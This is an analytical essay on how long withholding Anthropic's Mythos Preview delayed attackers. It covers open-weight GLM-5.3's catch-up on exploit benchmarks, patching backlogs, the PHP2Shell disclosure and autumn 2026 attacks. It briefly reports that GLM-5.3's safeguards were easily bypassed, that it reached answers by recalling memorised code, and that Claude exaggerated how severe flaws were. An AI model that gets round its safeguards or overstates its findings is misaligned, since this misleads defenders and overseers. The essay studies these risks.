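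Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The US government's notices from 2 December were harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three agencies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge which assessment is more accurate without the details, and both companies sell the kind of model that made the discoveries.

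This case is closer to withholding a flaw than to withholding a model, because a remedy exists. The US institute NIST designed its post-quantum standards to resist future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies will move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away. Moving the whole internet to them will probably take much longer than installing a Windows update.

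How long the secret lasts again depends on how soon others find the same weaknesses. The companies haven't said whether they found the same ones as each other. If they did, two teams reached the same result within months of each other, and a third could do so soon. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find, and a rival could break something important without rediscovering these. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

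Like Project Zero's early notices, the announcement gave defenders notice to prepare without revealing how to attack, but it also showed anyone with a strong model that this kind of search can succeed. Saying nothing would have kept that secret, but it would have left everyone else with less reason to hurry. Speed matters more here than with most flaws because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it finds the weakness. Changing the encryption later won't protect the messages it has already copied.

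## How long does a head start last, and what did defenders do with it?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the first open-weight model to come close to it at building exploits was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the parameters for two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model. If the delay was exactly two weeks, attackers could download GLM-5.3 from 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

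The head start lasted a little under five months, counting from April, when the partners who were supposed to use it got the model. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff got the model, it lasted 185 days, or about six months. Logan Graham of Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months.

### How testers measure the lag

The usual way to measure a head start is to find the closed model that an open-weight model performs like and count the months between their releases. Britain's AISI did this for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as attacking websites and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore put the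 lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

These short tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million and used all 96 of its tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models. On short tasks, extra search seems to have helped open and closed models about equally.

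The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also estimated a head start of about four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better will solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI combined four cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6.

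Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of about 15 cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the average lag across all kinds of tasks since January 2026 at four months, so open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than at most other tasks.

In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-step attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress from a closed model with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

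### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In September 2026, Anthropic directly compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview by having each model make 410 attempts to build a browser exploit (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The totals don't show whether the two models could exploit the same flaws.

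Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting a rival's free model as dangerous, but the result also made Anthropic's own restricted model look less exceptional. Other testers' findings on GLM-5.3 broadly agree with Anthropic's. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at building exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

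Open-weight models improved quickly over the summer on ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome's engine. In its July report, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%. Later that month, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, reported 32% for Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai ran its own test, but its score for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, according to KrASIA, only three points higher than CAISI's.

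The gap was wider on ExploitGym. With two hours per flaw, GLM-5.3 exploited a third fewer flaws than Mythos Preview had, although the two results may come from different set-ups. KrASIA reports that Z.ai itself considers GLM-5.3 weaker at the deeper stages of exploitation.

GLM-5.3's results for finding flaws should be read with more caution. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which Axios noted was better than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, and code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered, which isn't possible with a new program. Closed models do this too, so the ranking may not change much, but it makes high scores a poor guide to how many unknown flaws a model would find.

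One widely reported price came from the same Anthropic study. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote, says a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That is the model cost of one attack that worked, while the roughly $100,000 Epoch AI spent on Chrome covers a whole search that failed. Epoch AI also made GLM-5.3 pick out a useful fix by itself and attack the version of Chrome that was current that day. Anthropic's exploit tests have usually started from a known flaw in an older version. If this one did too, $20.40 is roughly what it costs to attack someone who hasn't updated Chrome, and we can't infer much from it about the cost of attacking someone who has.

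### Why the estimates differ

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, four benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, about 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
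| Irregular, attacks with many steps | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 8 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, browser exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 5 months |

Much of the variation in lag comes from the skill being tested. For both GLM models, the lag is longest on attacks that require a long plan and shorter on self-contained jobs, such as building an exploit for a given flaw. These jobs are also easier to practise in training because a computer can check the result.

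Luck can also make the measured lag between closed and open models longer. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a given score often had a lucky result, and that testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Closed models therefore get more chances to pass a score early.

The same article distinguishes two ways to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI looked backward, asking how old a closed model was when GLM-5.2 matched it. The forward-looking measure matters more for withholding, because defenders in April needed to know how long an open-weight model would take to match Mythos Preview. The two measures give the same answer only if progress is steady, and Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have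 needed 11 to 14 months to catch up. AISI warned that its figure didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

By August, models such as GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models, which put it level with those of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But in Anthropic's browser test, such models had nearly matched Mythos Preview. The head start was therefore shortest for exploit building, the skill Anthropic had most wanted to keep from attackers, and probably still remained in August for long attacks on whole networks.

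### Rival models and copying

Attackers could also turn to other closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and AISI counted it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it had observed. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on CAISI's set of 285 hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview, but it scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By late June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

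For some tasks, the head start over rival companies lasted a few weeks at most and was over by the end of April. However, OpenAI's models were less useful to criminals than GLM-5.3, because OpenAI could monitor how people used them and required organisations to register for the most capable ones. Defenders worried about anonymous criminals therefore had until late August.

People disagree about whether the withheld or restricted models helped competitors catch up. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers, which is usually cheaper than training it from scratch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. It gave a different explanation for GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in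 Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai said it had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from more training in artificial environments.

If Z.ai is right, keeping Mythos Preview private did little to delay GLM-5.3. If distillation mattered, withholding had an extra benefit, because nobody can train on the answers of a model they can't query. The public release of Fable 5 in June would then have shortened the head start, though not by much for exploits, since its safeguards block most requests to build them. Nobody has published evidence that settles this. Each side also has a commercial reason for its account, since American developers want to keep others from copying them and Z.ai wants credit for its own work.

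### From possible flaws to fixes

Anthropic counted defenders' results in two groups of software, one of which was its partners' own. After about a month, it reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in that group. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave examples of faster patching, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches, but did not say how many of these vulnerabilities the partners had fixed. It said it would give details after the fixes had reached users.

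The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) tracks each step on a public dashboard. The May figures below, also from Anthropic (2026), cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures include finds by other Claude models.

| Step | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
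| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

Not every flaw went through all the stages in these rows. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for that. Maintainers already knew about some of the confirmed flaws and had no plans to fix others.

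Human checking limits how many flaws Anthropic can report, as the company says, but maintainers fix flaws even more slowly. In the 164 days between the two counts, the firms checked about 27 flaws a day, and maintainers received about 21 reports a day but fixed only about three. The number of reported flaws without a recorded fix grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At three a day, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

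Maintainers have done somewhat better than that, because some reports are wrong and need no fix, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. But maintainers could have kept up only if Anthropic had missed more than five of every six fixes. Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

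Maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%, compared with about 2% of all other flaws. The share of all flaws fixed therefore understates how much the fixes reduced the danger.

The count from the end of August, when GLM-5.3 became downloadable, matters most for the head start. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the dashboard after an update that month, when it listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes, or 1.6%. Anthropic's more detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, criticised the totals for not adding up.

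Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated how dangerous the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In May, the outside firms gave those ratings to 62.4% of the flaws they had checked. Garrity's doubts about false alarms are less convincing. The ledger listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and it gets a new number.

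Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they couldn't check. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint, because Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before releasing the details, and outsiders can later confirm that the details haven't changed. But they can check only flaws whose details are already public, and the ledger doesn't include the partners' 10,000 findings.

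Z.ai had the same difficulty. Its own list of flaws found by GLM models had 2,436 entries on 18 August, but Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of them, according to noze.

### Firefox and a factory controller

The best result came from Mozilla. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. A few weeks earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had described a two-week search with Opus 4.6 that found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The search with Mythos Preview therefore found about 12 times as many, even though the earlier search had already removed some of the easier flaws. Neither account shows how much Mozilla and Anthropic spent on each search, so part of the increase may come from searching longer.

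Mozilla had the advantages of owning Firefox's code, employing people who know it well and releasing a new version every few weeks, which most copies install automatically. A flaw found in April could be gone from most users' computers by May. But Firefox still wasn't safe, since GLM-5.3 built working exploits for it in September and October.

The same process takes much longer for devices with built-in software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a perfect imitation of a bank's website. WolfSSL's maintainers fixed the flaw, and the dashboard counts it as patched. But each manufacturer must then build the fix into its own product, test it and send it out, and the owners have to install it. The update may require a factory to stop production or a medical device to go through new safety tests.

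The dashboard also lists flaws in open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data, and in DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health data. Nobody has published figures on how many owners of such systems have installed the fixes.

Suppose a fix was ready on 7 May, 113 days before GLM-5.3's release. If 90% of users install it within a week, which Microsoft's update service lets organisations do, nearly all of them are safe by the time attackers get the model. If owners of industrial devices install it at an invented rate of 2% a month, about 93% of the devices are still vulnerable. For those devices, the head start delayed most of the harm but prevented little of it, and published fixes may even have shown attackers where the flaws were.

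New partners also had little time. On 2 June, about 150 more organisations were due to join the original 50, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, anyone could use Fable 5, and within three months anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### Could public models have done the work?

By May, Anthropic said that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. It had just released Claude Security, a tool that lets companies scan their code and draft fixes with a public model, Opus 4.7. Companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in the whole programme up to November.

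The comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview because those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes mostly depend on volunteers. Anthropic also didn't break the 2,100 down by severity. Still, the comparison suggests that defenders' progress depended more on who had time to fix the code than on which model found the flaw.

The dashboard leads to a similar conclusion. If public models could have found only a fifth of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported, maintainers would still have received about 1,000 reports, more than the 629 they fixed. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws.

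But a fifth of the flaws might not include the most dangerous ones. If only Mythos Preview could find those, and maintainers fixed them first, public models would have done much less good than one would expect from the count alone. Public models would also have raised more false alarms, adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded. The evidence on how many flaws they would have found varies widely. In the two Firefox searches, Opus 4.6 found 8% as many as Mythos Preview, but in Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points it probably caused more of the mild crashes per dollar than Mythos Preview did.

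Public models could have helped most with patching, the step that was furthest behind. Defenders didn't need Mythos Preview to write and test a patch for a flaw already described, and Opus 4.7 was doing this in May. Anthropic's support for defenders went mostly into credits for using Mythos Preview. Spending more of it on people to check reports and release fixes would probably have closed more of the 5,087 flaws before August than further searching did.

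## What happened after a comparable model could be downloaded?

From the end of August 2026, anyone could run GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Fasano and colleagues found its safeguards easy to bypass and judged that it significantly increased malicious users' ability to attack. The release was therefore a rough natural experiment on what happens when everyone can get such a model.

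### What each side predicted

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that other models would soon have Mythos Preview's abilities and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Three days later, Rob Wiblin said on his podcast that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would have zero-days for almost all software. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and often defends open-weight models, collected these predictions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

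Others expected less harm. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compared stronger AI to better lock cutters for bicycle thieves in a place where many bicycles are unlocked anyway. Lambert argued in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that cyberattacks were a more tangible danger than the dangers earlier feared from open models, but that people were still exaggerating it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expected criminals to do billions of dollars of damage but not to cause a catastrophe.

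| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Attacks shut down essential services in many places, or losses jump far above the trend | Several months with neither |
| Billions in damage, but no catastrophe | A clear rise in theft and extortion, with open-weight models tied to many cases | No rise, or something much worse |
| Little change | Attacks grow at about the old rate, mostly through stolen passwords and old flaws | A sharp rise soon after August |

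Anthropic's warning is the hardest to refute, because Anthropic wrote "could" and gave no date. Wiblin's prediction was about April, when almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were patched, so events in the autumn test it only indirectly.

### Black October

In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public within a few days that people on X started calling the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight problems from about one week, including Linux flaws that someone had posted in the wrong group chat. The two most serious items were flaws that defenders had found and were fixing, although a list like this can look like a wave of attacks.

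One flaw was in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code. It could let an attacker run code on a company's own GitLab server without logging in, and it affected every version since 2014. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports that a researcher who uses the name joaxcar found it, and does not name an AI model. It was the fourth serious flaw joaxcar had reported in the same component in a month, and the second with the maximum severity score of 10. As of 22 October, GitLab knew of no attacks using the flaw. Administrators who had installed the fix for the previous flaw nine days earlier had to update again.

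The other was PHP2Shell, the researchers' name for two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

In 2024, a developer working on PHP noticed the first signs of one of these flaws while fixing another problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team could imagine an attack but couldn't construct one or agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

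On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP that OpenAI paid for. Twelve days later it reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz used that model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. Defenders therefore found PHP2Shell with closed models, before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

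OpenAI, which sells one of those models, presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

This case only partly supports the critics of withholding. GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than Mythos Preview and exploited more flaws on ExploitGym, so the case doesn't show what an earlier model could have done. But the Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, and it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing how dangerous the flaw was. Experts with a public model may have found something the restricted model missed, although the Mythos scan may have been less thorough.

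### How the secret got out

The patch came 71 days after Calif's report. PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install, so the team had to coordinate with distributors such as Debian and Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could block attacks on unpatched sites. Everyone had agreed to wait until 22 October.

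On 20 October, a user posted the flaws' identification numbers on the forum Hacker News. The user didn't know about the agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post didn't explain how the flaws worked, but the security firm watchTowr confirmed that they were real. PHP then brought its release forward by a day, according to *PHP2Shell* (2026) from The Hacker News, a news site unrelated to the forum.

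Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of software, then published its patched copies more than six hours early, letting attackers see the fix sooner. Its chief executive said that reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes, in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), argues that the evidence doesn't support those reports.

Attackers tried to use the flaws before the patch came out. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Amazon dated the first probes to four days before the flaws became public, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. If Amazon is right, someone may have known about the flaws before the leak on the forum, either from an earlier leak or by finding them independently. But on 22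 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen any attempt succeed.

Most of the visible disruption came from precautions. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that British and European cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and that companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. Silcock also lists outages at British government sites, the art site DeviantArt and some services of the foundation behind Wikipedia. The flaws did real harm by prompting these outages, but the outages don't show that attackers with a new model were bringing down public services.

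### Few confirmed break-ins

Confirmed victims emerged slowly. The security company Palo Alto Networks initially reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency, but later said it couldn't confirm how they had got in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) published the correction.

On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which the researcher had set up so that attacks were likely to succeed. By 29 October, the security company GreyNoise had counted six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), and the US government had added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

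Greig also describes the best-documented case, which the security company Dream investigated. A suspected Chinese group identified about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet, narrowed these to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24. On 22 of them, the attackers only left themselves a way back in, but they stole passwords and private keys from a network affiliated with the US government.

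The group combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the group's exploit was not a copy of any public one.

The attackers left evidence of AI use, but it doesn't point to GLM-5.3 or show which model, if any, built the exploit. Dream found that they had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents, and had set up a hacking platform to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them.

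PHP2Shell was a good opportunity for anyone with GLM-5.3, because they could work from a published patch and a huge number of servers ran PHP. But Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, said attackers had made slower progress than his agency had planned for. Jake Knott of watchTowr said reliable and indiscriminate attacks were still not happening about a week after the whole industry had started spending its AI budgets on PHP2Shell.

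Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation found that several exploits people had shown off on social media worked only on a specially altered copy of PHP. Skilled teams did better. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary servers, and a team at the startup Tolmo built one in less than a day.

A powerful model and a published patch were not enough to let just anyone attack most of the web within a week. This counts against the most alarming predictions and suggests that expertise still mattered. It is weaker evidence about what the best attackers could do, because anyone with a reliable exploit had good reason to keep it secret.

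### The rest of the autumn

Some attacks that autumn were much larger than the known PHP2Shell break-ins. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that in early October an extortion group called n0n got into more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies through a firm that provided their IT services. Storm-0940 used a similar route later that month, attacking through ConnectWise.

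*Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October. The Hacker News' November *Weekly Recap* (2026) lists 15,000 hacked websites and a cryptocurrency theft of $6.43 billion, probably the one from Binance. That theft is more than four times the size of the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit in 2025.

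The Binance theft has no known link to any model. If an open-weight model had made it possible, the theft alone would confirm the prediction of billions in damage. Lambert also notes that the cryptocurrency industry has such a long history of hacks that it is a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm.

The main events, with the defenders' discoveries and the attacks kept apart, were these:

| Event | Discovery or attack? | AI model tied to it |
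|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell flaws, August | Discovery | GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon at Wiz |
| GitLab flaws, September and October | Discovery | None known |
| Extortion of ports and shipping companies, October | Attack | None known |
| Storm-0940's attack through ConnectWise, October | Attack | None known, though it used a framework that works with any model |
| Break-ins through firewalls, October | Attack | DeepSeek and Kimi set up, Claude Code installed |
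| Theft from Binance, October | Attack | None known |

Official assessments in November were mostly warnings about the future. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warning of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. The agency thought it highly likely that by 2028 criminals would have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. It also expected attackers to become less careful about being caught, because AI would let them replace lost access at almost no cost.

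In the same week, European and American agencies warned about attacks on industrial refrigeration systems. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the attacks a reminder to connect fewer systems to the internet, and cited a count of 10,300 exposed refrigeration units worldwide. If attackers can reach this equipment directly, they may not need a strong model to interfere with it.

By early December, then, the autumn had brought some very large attacks, but none with a credible public link to GLM-5.3.

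### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

On 6 October, before most of these events, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, people had been able to download it for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more attacks after such a release, but thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger.

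The claim drew steady criticism. Some people replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered with the April quotations from Wiblin, Anthropic and Mowshowitz, and argued that what the public and the US government had heard mattered more than the exact words.

Black October followed. On 25 October, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models. Five days later, Lambert largely stood by the claim, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert expected that companies would have to change how they worked with software, which would be expensive and turbulent. Lambert still thought people would muddle through, and took reports that emergency responders were overstretched as a sign that the system was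 working.

Lambert also pointed out that an attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. This fits the evidence that most attackers are limited by something other than a lack of exploits.

But even if Lambert is right, withholding could still have reduced harm. A world that is "more or less fine" can include many more thefts and ransomware attacks than it would have had otherwise. Lambert's argument is stronger against people who want to ban open-weight models as a catastrophic threat than against a company that delays its own model by a few months.

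### Why the record is a weak test

The autumn doesn't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had nearly five months to patch in between. Mozilla, for example, had already fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview helped it find in Firefox. This head start may be one reason the autumn wasn't worse, which favours withholding.

It probably isn't the main reason, though. By late August, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had found, so thousands remained for anyone with GLM-5.3 to find. If unpatched flaws and a strong model were enough to cause a disaster, there should have been clearer signs of one by December.

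Many attacks also take a long time to discover. Earlier zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, so a campaign that began in early September 2026 and lasted that long wouldn't become known until the following July. The firewall attackers mostly set up ways to get back in later. In another suspected campaign, North Korean hackers probed PHP servers slowly to avoid setting off alarms, according to the security company CYFIRMA.

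Attackers may also need months to build new tools around a model. If GLM-5.3 takes about four months to have an effect, as GLM-5.2 may have, the effect won't start to show until late December. Old servers will also stay open to attack for years. In a 20 October count cited by The Hacker News, 59% of the 1.5 million servers that reported their PHP version were running one that PHP's developers no longer supported.

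Because of these delays, the record so far probably understates the harm, which again favours withholding. The delays don't support the prediction of an immediate disaster, because nobody could overlook power cuts or bank failures for ten months.

The lack of known cases is less reassuring because it is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. No company has a record of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own computers, so investigators depend on traces the attacker failed to delete. They can also wrongly blame AI for an attack because its commands look machine-made. This uncertainty weakens the evidence for both sides, especially for Lambert's argument of 6 October, which relied on the absence of public evidence.

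Closed models were improving at the same time. Defenders used them to find PHP2Shell, and attackers could reach them through stolen or fraudulent accounts. Whether or not attacks rise in the winter, the result therefore wouldn't clearly favour withholding an open-weight model. Part of any increase may come from closed models, and withholding wouldn't have prevented that part. If there is no increase, the reason may be that defenders were using better models too.

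The main problem is that we can't observe what would have happened without GLM-5.3. A very large effect would be obvious anyway, but a moderate one might not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are normally between 900 and 1,100 serious attacks a month. People would notice if GLM-5.3 doubled that number, but if it added 100 a month, the total could still fall within the normal range. At $20,000 of harm each, the extra attacks would cost $24 million a year, a large loss but far too small to stand out next to a single theft of $6.43 billion.

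The record is much better for ruling out a sudden disaster than for measuring the smaller harm that withholding might prevent. Researchers could get closer to a fair comparison by tracking, for example, attacks on users of Firefox, which GLM-5.3 exploited in Epoch AI's tests, and Chrome, which it didn't. If criminals are using the model to exploit browsers, attacks on Firefox users should rise faster than attacks on Chrome users in the months after August. However, Firefox has far fewer users, so criminals might ignore it even if exploits for it are easy to produce.

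## Is withholding better than release with safeguards or vetted access?

In April, Anthropic had more options than keeping Mythos Preview from the public or selling it to everyone without restrictions. During 2026, developers and the US government tried four other policies on similar models:

| Policy | Whom it stops | Whom it lets through | Cost to honest users | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
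| Withholding (Mythos Preview) | Nearly everyone | Chosen partners, and anyone who steals access | Defenders outside the programme must use weaker models | Yes, by releasing the model later |
| Release with safeguards (Fable 5) | Most people who ask for help with attacks | People who get round the blocks | A weaker model answers some harmless requests | Yes, by changing the blocks or switching the model off |
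| Vetted access (Mythos 5, OpenAI's Daybreak) | People who fail the checks or avoid them | Approved users, and anyone who takes over their accounts | They must apply, prove who they are and accept monitoring | Yes, one account at a time |
| Delayed open-weight release (GLM-5.3) | Nearly everyone, for two weeks | Everyone after that | A short wait | Not once people have copies |
| Government order (June 2026) | Every customer, in practice | Nobody at first, then a few American organisations | They lose the model without warning | Yes, by lifting the order |

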